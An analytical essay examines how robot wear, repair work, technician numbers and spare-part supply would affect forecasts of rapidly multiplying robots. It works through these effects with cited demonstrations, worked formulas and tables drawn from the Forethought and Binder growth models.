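In a demonstration called ALOHA Unleashed, a pair of robot arms slotted a replacement finger into another robot's gripper, New Atlas reports. The researchers said the arms worked autonomously and the video was one continuous shot. They had trained a control model for this particular job. A joint motor is harder to fit because its shaft has to line up with the gearbox and the joint has to carry a load afterwards.

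Factory machines routinely tighten screws when the product is new and in a known position. A more adaptable robot, running software from Skild AI, fastened 16 screws in a computer assembly demonstration with the manufacturer Foxconn. NVIDIA, whose computers it was assembling, says the robot could adapt to disturbances.

Once the new motor is in, the controller needs the exact angle of the joint. If the angle is off by one degree at the elbow, a hand half a metre from the elbow will be almost 9 mm out of place. Columbia Engineering describes a robot that learned the shape of its own body by watching itself through one ordinary camera, a method that could also track wear and damage. The method might give a rough calibration, but fitting a bearing would probably require a more precise reference, such as a metal block that the arm can touch. The last step is a test run, which FANUC already carries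 out automatically on new robots.

A robot is less likely to complete an eight-step repair than any single step of it. Skild AI's S1 model can attempt an unfamiliar job after seeing one video of it, without further training. In the company's own tests on new jobs with several steps, S1 succeeded at each step about 66% of the time, compared with 9% for a similar system. At that rate, a robot that could not correct its mistakes would complete an eight-step repair less than 4% of the time. S1 can recover from some errors, so it might do better.

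For rare repairs, learning from one video could matter more than the current success rate. Skild estimates that a short video is worth about 380 hands-on examples, which would take a person 50–100 hours to collect. A technician would still have to work out how to fix an unusual fault the first time, but a single video of the repair could then be used for every robot of the same model.

### Batteries, data centres and chip factories

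Walker S2, a humanoid robot from UBTech, can change its own battery. David Edwards (2025) explains in *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* that it carries two packs, and one typically runs low after two hours of walking or four hours of standing. The robot goes to a charging station and swaps the pack for a fresh one in under three minutes, while the other pack keeps it running.

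UBTECH advertises this as continuous operation but gives no success rate. A robot that walked continuously would need about 12 battery changes a day, so even a 99% success rate would mean a failed change roughly every eight days. Batteries are also much easier to replace than motors, because UBTECH designed the pack to be removed, it is always in the same place, and the robot does not have to diagnose anything.

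Data centres are a harder test for repair robots, though their surroundings are fairly standard. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes trials at two of Meta's sites. Two robots have been practising network cabling in Iowa since June 2025, but they are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing arms that restart servers or reseat components. One worker thought a robot that succeeded at swapping cables could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles.

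The trials have also exposed basic problems. Meta's inventory robots have greyscale cameras, so they cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not ready for the dense cabling of one of NVIDIA's newer systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

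Microsoft is developing robots that handle network cables and clean optical fibres. Its researchers rank repair automation on a scale that ends at level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. DCD reports that they found even the basic robotics for levels 1 and 2 challenging, but expected levels 3 and 4 to be easier after that. This may be too optimistic if the last repairs to be automated are the rare ones.

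There is less evidence from chip factories. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Texas Instruments has bought UBTech's Walker S2 robots for its plants, but UBTech's partnerships with big technology companies have not gone beyond pilots and early tests. The purchase does not show that humanoids can do the machine repairs that Lee thinks keep people in chip factories.

### Carrying on with broken parts

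A robot can sometimes keep working after a part fails, which makes the repair less urgent but still necessary. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes a controller trained on 100,000 simulated robots with different bodies. The company then tested the controller on robots that were not used in training.

When the developers cut off a four-legged robot's lower legs, it struggled for seven or eight seconds, then learned to walk by swinging its thighs further. With a controller trained for only one robot, it flipped over. When they locked a knee, the robot shifted its weight to its other three legs and walked after two or three seconds. Another robot switched to walking when its wheels jammed, and went back to rolling when they came free.

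Skild chose which examples to show, and all of them concern balance and movement. A robot with a dead finger may have no other way to hold a screwdriver. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* describes how a robot's modules can share resources to bring a dead module back into use. This also helps the robot keep working, without repairing the original fault.

Tolerating failed parts reduces workshop visits more than it reduces the number of parts that need replacing. In the robot with 60 joints that each last 60,000 hours on average, the first joint fails after about 1,000 hours and the second roughly 1,017 hours later. If the robot can work with one dead joint, it needs a technician only about half as often, but the technician has two joints to fix. The main benefits are less travel and downtime, and being able to choose when to do the repair.

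### One technician for every 20 robots

If people do the repairs, the number of technicians needed is:

Technicians = robots × repairs per robot per year × hours per repair ÷ hours a technician works per year

Suppose each robot needs 20 repairs a year, each repair takes five hours, and a technician works 2,000 hours a year. One technician can then look after 20 robots. If the robots work around the clock and lose 20 hours per breakdown, 20 repairs a year means about 420 working hours between failures. A million robots would need 50,000 technicians, and twice as many robots would need twice as many technicians unless repairs became rarer or quicker.

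| Doublings | Robots | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 400,000 |
| 5 | 32 million | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 128 million | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 51 million |

Training technicians could become a problem before the total number of workers does. If the number of robots doubled every year and training took two years, 200,000 people would have to start training in the first year. There would be only 50,000 to 100,000 technicians that year to both teach them and repair robots.

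The number of technicians would stay at 50,000 only if human repair time per robot halved each time the number of robots doubled. After ten doublings, it would have fallen from 100 hours a year to about six minutes. Robots would then be doing nearly all the repairs, or hardly ever breaking down.

Still, people could maintain a very large robot workforce. Working around the clock at human speed, 20 robots do as much as about 80 people, so one technician for those 20 adds little human labour. This supports Binder's view that a little remaining human work need not stop rapid growth. But if the technicians left and nobody replaced them, half the robots would break down within about 12 days.

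### Swappable modules and central workshops

Replacing a robot's whole forearm is easier than finding and changing the worn motor inside it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study, proposes standard replaceable joints, cameras, controllers and cables for the robots that would maintain a data centre in space. Mobile robots would bring parts to fixed arms, and the fixed arms would repair the mobile robots. Each service area would have a complete spare robot or equivalent modules. People would step in only when everything else had failed.

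This arrangement works only if enough robots are fit to repair the others. Suppose there are four robots, each available 95% of the time, and any two can do the critical repairs. If they fail independently, the chance that fewer than two are available is:

0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The service is therefore available 99.95% of the time. The study calls this figure optimistic because a fault in shared software, power or tool storage could stop several robots at once. It recommends using robots of different designs, along with simple rails and winches that work without local power.

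*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a much simpler robot, built at Columbia University from replaceable motorised bars. The bars stretch from 28 cm to 43 cm and stick together with magnets. Six of them form a pyramid-shaped frame, and a seventh acts as a walking stick. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts, pulls in its magnets and drops off.

In one experiment, the robot attached itself to a replacement bar, shed the dead one, toppled over twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement after a little over three minutes. It could then walk again, but a person had controlled the bars from a keyboard, and the robot needed a sloping floor to pick up the new one. In a separate test, the researchers let robots fall off a 30 cm ledge to see if they could reassemble themselves, and several attempts failed. The robot could not make the replacement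 bars, which were finished products with their own motors, computers and batteries.

Companies can redesign equipment so that robots can replace its parts. SoftBank has developed a server rack without cables so that robots can swap faulty units more easily, according to Robotics and Automation News. But replacing whole modules can be expensive. If a $300 motor inside a $3,000 forearm fails every 500 hours, discarding the forearm each time costs $6 per working hour, compared with 60 cents for replacing only the motor. Connectors between modules also add weight and can fail.

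The owner can avoid most of that cost by sending the forearm to a central workshop, where a robot could work at a bench with good lighting, the right tools and many examples of the same fault. Repartly, a German company, uses three collaborative robots to sort, inspect and solder circuit boards from household appliances, according to Mobility Engineering's *Cobots Repair and Refurbish Electronic Appliances for a Sustainable Future* (2025). Robots therefore already do some commercial repair work, but on small, flat parts that somebody has removed from the appliance.

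For larger machines, rebuilding used parts is still mostly manual. KIT says high wages push the work from Germany to Eastern Europe. Jan Baumgärtner hopes automation will eventually make repair cheaper than replacement. But eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* (2026) notes that his team's research does not yet include costs or results from commercial use.

Workshops also need a stock of spares to cover the time that modules are away:

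Modules away = failures per day × days until the module returns

If 1,000 robots each fail 20 times a year, and each failure sends one module to a workshop, about 55 modules leave every day. If each takes two weeks to return, about 770 are away at any time. With ten modules per robot, the owner needs spares equal to about 8% of the modules installed. That is affordable, so workshops look like a good way to make repair more like production, except when the damage is to the frame or connectors that hold the modules together.

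### Guided workers and disposable robots

AI guidance could also let unskilled people do repairs, which would mainly make it faster to find technicians. If training took a month instead of two years, the number of robots could double every year with only about one trainee for every 17 technicians. But if guided beginners took twice as long per repair, a million robots would need 100,000 beginners. Guidance could therefore speed up the growth of a robot workforce considerably, but that workforce would still depend on people.

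Disposable robots would need no repairs. A factory would replace a broken robot with a new one, and machines could recover the metal from the old one without taking it apart carefully. This would suit automated factories, which are already much better at production than at repair. But a million robots that worked around the clock and lasted 1,000 hours each would need almost 9 million replacements a year, about 90 times FANUC's annual output. If they lasted 20,000 hours, they would need about 440,000 a year.

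It would usually make more sense to throw away only the cheap parts that wear fastest, such as fingertips, and repair or reuse the rest. Robots could then avoid many delicate repairs without such enormous production. Like modules and workshops, this still requires a steady supply of new parts.

### Spare parts and NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a NASA summer study called *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* examined whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself. Its participants imagined landing about 100 tonnes of equipment, including robots for mining, assembly and repair. The factory would use lunar soil and sunlight to build another like itself in about a year.

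The participants cited earlier work on space manufacturing that put the achievable closure, or self-supplied share, at 90–96%. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light enough to transport but hard to make. These could include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

At 96% closure by weight, each 100-tonne copy of the factory needs four tonnes of imported parts. Starting from one factory, ten doublings would produce 1,023 new ones and require about 4,100 tonnes of imports. Even a factory that stopped growing would need imported spares, because a repair robot can't replace a failed bearing without one. If a tenth of the factory's equipment wore out each year, and the imported parts wore out at the same rate, it would need 400 kg of them annually.

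Measuring closure by weight can make a system look more independent than it is. A 50-gram motor controller is less than 0.1% of a 60 kg robot's weight, but the joint won't move without it. In the elbow, the housing is probably the easiest part to make, since an ordinary machine tool can cut it from metal. Bearings need very hard, almost perfectly round balls, and strong magnets usually need rare-earth metals that are difficult to separate. The chips in the controller and position sensor are even harder to make, because they need a chip factory full of specialised machines whose own lenses, pumps and chips also have to be replaced.

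A robot population could become self-sufficient more easily if engineers accepted worse parts. Some motors work without rare-earth magnets, although they may be heavier, and motor controllers can use older types of chip. But the AI systems directing the robots would probably still need advanced chips, which are the most difficult part of the supply chain.

Stockpiling chips and bearings would provide some time. If the robots use U spare parts a year at first, and their number doubles every year, their total use over t years is:

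U × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

A stock of parts that would last ten years at the initial rate of use would run out after three years if the robots kept multiplying. If they stopped multiplying, they would have the full ten years to learn how to make those parts themselves.

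## How wear and repair change forecasts of robot growth

A stock of robots can grow only if the robots earn enough to replace those that wear out and to buy more. Forethought and Binder both estimate that fully automated industry could double in about a year. Wear affects one of Forethought's estimates much more than Binder's, mainly because Binder counts all the other machinery as well as the robots.

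### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates in Forethought's research note. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI able to control it. The first asks how long machinery takes to produce its own value:

Doubling time = value of the machinery ÷ value it adds in a year

Value added is the value of a factory's products minus the cost of the materials used to make them. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion, or about 2.1 years of value added. (The note has "billions", which must be a typo.)

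Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure for several factors. Complicated factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth a little. Human labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing machinery, and robots would also cost money, but factories without people could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar expect the longer hours to outweigh the labour costs. Very capable AI might also run everything well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

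The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself:

Doubling time = price of the robot ÷ what it earns in a year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The summary table in their note inverts both payback ratios, which would give about six months for the machinery and 2.4 years for the robot, but the worked examples calculate them correctly.

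Five months is too short a doubling time, they explain, because a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot has to cover ten times as much of that cost. Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for the factory. A robot then costs $80,000 + $20,000 × 10 ÷ T, where T is the doubling time in years, and it pays for itself within one doubling time if T is about 1.1. If the whole price paid for the factory, T would be about two years.

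Building factories very quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise the estimate to one to two years. They then lower it back to about a year or less because AI would replace the human mental work that goes into making robots. They trust this method less than the first. Their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" for the real world, which is more cautious than the year or so in the main text. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

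### Subtracting wear

Neither of these ratios allows for machines wearing out. The simplest way to include it is to work with growth rates:

Growth rate = yearly earnings ÷ price − 1 ÷ working life in years

Doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It appears in the formula because new robots start earning immediately, so the stock doubles before each original robot has earned enough to buy another. Without wear, a stock of $100,000 robots would double in 3.5 months instead of five. The formula assumes that owners spend all the earnings on more robots and that a robot is equally likely to wear out at any age.

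| Average working life | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No wear | 240% | 3.5 months |
| 5 years | 220% | 3.8 months |
| 1 year | 140% | 6 months |
| 6 months | 40% | 21 months |
| 5 months | 0% | Never |
| 4 months | −60% | Halves in 14 months |

If robots last five months, their number doesn't grow, but if they last six, it doubles every 21 months. Extending their life from one year to five shortens the doubling time by about two months. So robots don't need to last very long, but their number falls quickly if they wear out before they pay for themselves.

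If every robot lasted exactly six months, instead of six months on average, the stock would double in about 11 months. Most robots in a growing stock are new, so few would be old enough to fail. The break-even life would still be five months, or about 2,500 working hours at the 6,000 hours a year that Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions imply.

Wear also makes growth more sensitive to the price of robots. Forethought says that growth would double if robots became twice as easy to make, which is right if they don't wear out. But halving the price of robots that last six months would raise their growth rate sevenfold, from 40% to 280%. According to the note, robots and other machines would probably have to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The range is based on how costs have fallen in other industries, because there is no trustworthy data for robots. Such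 a fall in price would increase growth most for short-lived robots, provided they lasted long enough for their numbers to grow at all.

### Adding the repair bill

Repair costs come out of earnings:

Growth rate = (yearly earnings − yearly repair costs) ÷ price − 1 ÷ working life

Under the earlier assumptions about labour and parts, each repair to a $100,000 robot costs about $2,630. The table also uses a working life of 20,000 hours, or 3.3 years at 6,000 hours a year.

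| Robot | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's speed, no repairs | 210% | 4 months |
| Forethought's speed, one repair every 500 hours | 178% | 4.7 months |
| Forethought's speed, one repair every 168 hours | 116% | 7 months |
| A third of a person's speed, no repairs | 10% | 7 years |
| A third of a person's speed, one repair every 500 hours | −22% | Halves in 3 years |

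Robots that failed every week, like Lee's, would still multiply quickly if they worked twice as fast as people. At that speed, they would stop multiplying only if they failed more often than about once every 75 hours. But most robots in Epoch AI's review were 3–10 times slower than people. At a third of human speed, a robot would earn $40,000 a year, and wear alone would use up three-quarters of that. The assumed speed therefore matters more than any plausible assumption about repairs.

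The table assumes that enough technicians are available, although their number would have to double along with the number of robots. Robots might do the repairs instead. If they took three times as long as a technician, each repair would take 15 hours. With each robot failing once every 168 hours, repairs would take up 9% of all the robots' working time, and the stock of robots would double in about eight months instead of seven. If robots took ten times as long as a technician, the stock would double in 15 months.

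Even clumsy repair robots would be affordable if they could complete the repairs. If they could do only 90% of them, people would have to do the other 10%. Without people, each robot would work for an average of about 1,680 hours before it had a fault the repair robots couldn't fix. That is less than the 2,500 hours it needs to pay for itself, even before counting the cost of other repairs, so the number of robots would shrink. If they could do 99% of the repairs, a robot would last about 16,800 hours on average, and the number of robots could grow.

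### Binder's model of the whole economy

Binder's calculation, which he sets out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also covers the factories, power stations and mines that would have to multiply along with the robots. It uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The steps are:

- For every industry, he takes the materials it uses up to produce a dollar of output.
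- He adds the buildings and equipment it needs, and the share of them that wears out each year.
- He replaces workers with robots and computing, which become two additional industries.
- He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest when everything they produce goes back into production.

Along that path, every industry grows at the same rate, g, and nothing is left over:

Output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital

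Suppose, for example, that an economy with a single industry produces $100 of goods a year, uses up $50 of them as materials, and needs $70 of buildings and machines, of which $7 wears out each year. That leaves $43 for additional buildings and machines, so the economy can grow by 43 ÷ 70, or 61% a year. These figures are invented, but they give a rate close to Binder's for free labour and current working hours.

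He repeats the calculation for different working hours. "Round the clock" below means running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling, and "no stops" is a theoretical maximum. Each row adds another cost to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Current hours | Round the clock | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
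| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to become useful | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In Binder's summary case, growth before consumption is 0.59 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. He expects an autonomous economy to fall between the last two columns. Tables for other rich countries give similar results for free labour at current hours, mostly between 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France.

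*The AI Industrial Explosion* takes its wear rates from official depreciation estimates based on the ages at which companies retire their assets. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2–4%. Binder applies these rates regardless of how many hours a machine runs. If machines wore out in proportion to their output instead, growth with free labour would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points in the round-the-clock case, from 0.85 to roughly 0.83. If machines ran without any stops, it would fall by about nine points. Official depreciation also includes machines that companies retire because better ones have come out, so it probably overstates physical wear in an economy where technology doesn't change.

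Binder describes the robots' price, the electricity they use and the factories that make them, but not how long they last. If they lose value like other equipment, at 10–20% a year, they would last five to ten years on average. That would be long for a humanoid working around the clock. At 8,000 hours a year, it comes to 40,000 to 80,000 hours, and no humanoid maker has published evidence of a working life close to that.

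### How short a robot's life could be

Binder tests what happens if robots cost ten times as much, which can also show how much wear his economy could tolerate. In the round-the-clock case, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the economy doubles every 1.5 years instead of every 0.88 years. It would still grow far faster than any economy today, and Binder says in his article on the industrial explosion that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly. But it would affect the timing, since twelve doublings would take about 18 years instead of 11.

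To compare an expensive robot with a short-lived one, consider what it costs to keep one robot in service for a year:

Yearly charge = price × (growth rate + share of robots that wear out each year)

The growth rate is there because money tied up in a robot could have gone into other machinery that was multiplying at that rate. With 15% annual wear, a $300,000 robot in the slower economy costs $300,000 × (0.46 + 0.15), or $183,000 a year. A $30,000 robot, Binder's central case, would cost the same if 5.64 times the whole stock wore out each year:

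$30,000 × (0.46 + 5.64) = $183,000

That is an average life of 1 ÷ 5.64 years, or about two months. Repeating the calculation for current working hours, and for 10% and 20% wear, gives average lives of roughly two to three months. For a robot working around the clock, that is about 1,400 to 2,200 hours. Growth might be slightly faster than in Binder's test, because that test also made computing ten times as expensive.

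The same margin would also cover frequent repairs. The $30,000 robot costs about $28,000 a year in Binder's central case. Weekly repairs at $1,000 each would add about $52,000, bringing the total to about $80,000, less than half of the $183,000 in his test.

However, slow and expensive robots would use up the margin before wear did. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a $30,000 robot does the work of about four employees because it works at human speed around the clock. A $100,000 robot working at a third of human speed costs ten times as much for the same work. That is as bad as Binder's pessimistic test, even if the robot lasts for years.

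The one-industry example shows how these problems combine. Suppose the industry needs $2.50 worth of robots for its $100 of output, in addition to the $70 of other capital. If robots cost ten times as much for the same work, it needs $25 worth.

| Average robot life | Doubling time, $2.50 of robots | Doubling time, $25 of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 years (15% wear) | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 3.7 years |
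| 6 months | 1.3 years | Shrinks |
| 2.5 months | 1.6 years | Shrinks |
| 1 month | 3.9 years | Shrinks |

Cheap robots can wear out quickly without slowing growth much because they make up only about 3% of this industry's capital. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. A robot costs much less than the wages it replaces, while the factory around it costs as much as before. If robots are expensive for the work they do, they make up a large share of capital, and growth depends heavily on how long they last.

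Several other problems would slow Binder's economy about as much as the tenfold change he tests. Each row below changes one assumption in the round-the-clock case, before accounting for mining and delays.

| Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 |
| All power comes from solar panels with four-hour batteries | 0.45 |
| All power comes from nuclear plants | 0.50 |
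| Buildings become useful two years late | 0.49 |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times as much capital | 0.50 |

The solar and nuclear rows use projected costs for 2030. Once capable and reasonably cheap robots exist, forecasters worried about fast growth in physical industry have at least as much reason to study power stations and construction times as to study robot repair.

### Cheap machines that wear out sooner

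Rapid growth also makes it less worthwhile to pay for durability. Binder discusses this with Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode whose topics include why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. The yearly charge shows the reason. Compare a $30,000 robot that lasts one year with a $60,000 robot that lasts five, both doing the same work:

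| Return available elsewhere | $30,000 robot, one-year life | $60,000 robot, five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $31,500 | $15,000 |
| 59% a year | $47,700 | $47,400 |
| 95% a year | $58,500 | $69,000 |

At an ordinary interest rate of 5%, the durable robot costs less than half as much per year. At the growth rate in Binder's summary case, the two cost almost the same. At 95%, his highest growth rate with delays included, the short-lived robot is cheaper, because the extra $30,000 is better spent on another robot than on making the first one last four more years.

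This helps with worn joints and gearboxes, but robots would still need repair. A robot built to last a year can break sooner, and replacing it early because of a broken wire wastes most of its price. It also wouldn't make sense to build everything cheaply. A furnace that fails without warning can stop a whole plant, which would cost its owner far more than a new furnace.

The same reasoning suggests that today's robots are a poor guide to what a fast-growing economy would build. Manufacturers now sell to customers who can borrow cheaply and want machines to last. Binder's rates are based on 2017 production methods, and he expects considerably faster growth if those methods can change.

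### What the growth models assume about ability

None of these calculations tests whether robots can do the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that advanced AI would straightforwardly solve any lack of dexterity or intelligence, and then works out what would follow. Binder accepts that full automation may never happen, but calls this a question about technology rather than economics. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing the podcast, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

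Binder's tables count maintenance as labour and purchases within each industry, and he assumes that robots take over the labour. His model therefore replaces a technician who finds an intermittent fault in a rock crusher with a fraction of a $30,000 robot. If no robot can find the fault, the repair cannot be done at any price until people or better robots arrive. Without them, growth falls to zero once the crushers have failed, however cheap the robots are.

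Neither Forethought nor Binder counts breakdowns, repair hours or spare parts separately. A forecast that did so would need the time between failures for each main type of machine, the share of repairs that robots can complete, how long those repairs take, and the parts they use. Binder's depreciation rates cover ordinary machinery well because they reflect decades of experience, but people repaired the machines during that time.

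### From growth rates to dates

Lee's 10 to 20 years for getting from the first fully capable robot to at least 100 million sounds slow beside a forecast of doubling every year, but the two are closer than they look. The number of doublings needed is:

Doublings = log₂(final number ÷ starting number)

Going from 20,000 robots to 100 million takes about 12.3 doublings (log₂(5,000)). If this takes 10 to 20 years, the number of robots doubles every 10 to 20 months. In Binder's summary case, it doubles every 14 months.

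The answer depends on how many suitable robots exist at the start. In May 2025, Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made. That count included about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots and 19,000 of its smaller Nao robots, which talk to people and cannot do factory work, so the number of suitable robots was much lower. That number has grown since, so the table includes several starting points.

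| Suitable robots at the start | Doublings to reach 100 million | Time per doubling over 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6 | 4.5–9 months |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 10–20 months |
| 100,000 | 10 | 12–24 months |
| 1 million | 6.6 | 18–36 months |

If Lee's period starts with a single prototype, his forecast requires faster doubling than Binder's. This is conceivable, because existing factories could build the first few thousand robots. But Lee's 10 to 20 years must also include the time it takes to make the robots cheap to run and easy to repair, while Binder and Forethought largely assume they are so from the start.

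Existing factories could also speed up later stages. Binder modelled the transition from today's economy using a simpler version of the tables with 71 industries. In the model, a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. At first, the economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so total production takes several years to double. Electricity output doubles in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production grows much faster, from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, because robots start as such a small part of the economy.

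Suppose this means the stock grows from 20,000 robots to 20 million in four years, which is ten doublings, or one about every five months. If the stock then doubled every 1.2 years, it would reach 100 million almost three years later, or about seven years from the start. Epoch AI has also called production of 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 plausible, but only if demand rose very sharply.

The date growth starts matters more than any of these rates. The table shows when 20,000 capable robots would become 100 million.

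| Capable robots first available | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 14 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2036 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 2040 | 2046 | 2054 | 2060 |
| 2060 | 2066 | 2074 | 2080 |

Moving from Binder's 14 months to the slow end of Lee's range adds about six years. That is small compared with the 30 or 40 years his forecast implies before the first capable robot, so most of his disagreement with Cotra is about when that robot will arrive.

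Wear could still change these dates if robots' lifespans were close to the break-even life. In Forethought's robot example, 12.3 doublings would take about six years if each robot lasted a year, and 21 years if each lasted six months. Faster wear would also mean that factories had to make more robots. To double a stock of 100 million in a year, they would need to be making robots at a rate of about 89 million a year if each lasted five years, and 169 million a year if each lasted one.

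Cotra's forecast requires only millions of robots. Going from 20,000 to 5 million takes eight doublings. If capable robots arrived at the start of 2030, their number would have to double every nine months to get there by the start of 2036, when the forecast's ten years end.

If software is the main limit, as she believes, manufacturers could stockpile robot bodies before the software is ready. If they made 10,000 in 2026 and doubled output every year, they would have 150,000 by the start of 2030, and the stock would then need to double only every 14 months. Even if each robot lasted just two years, the 120,000 made in 2028 and 2029 would still be working.
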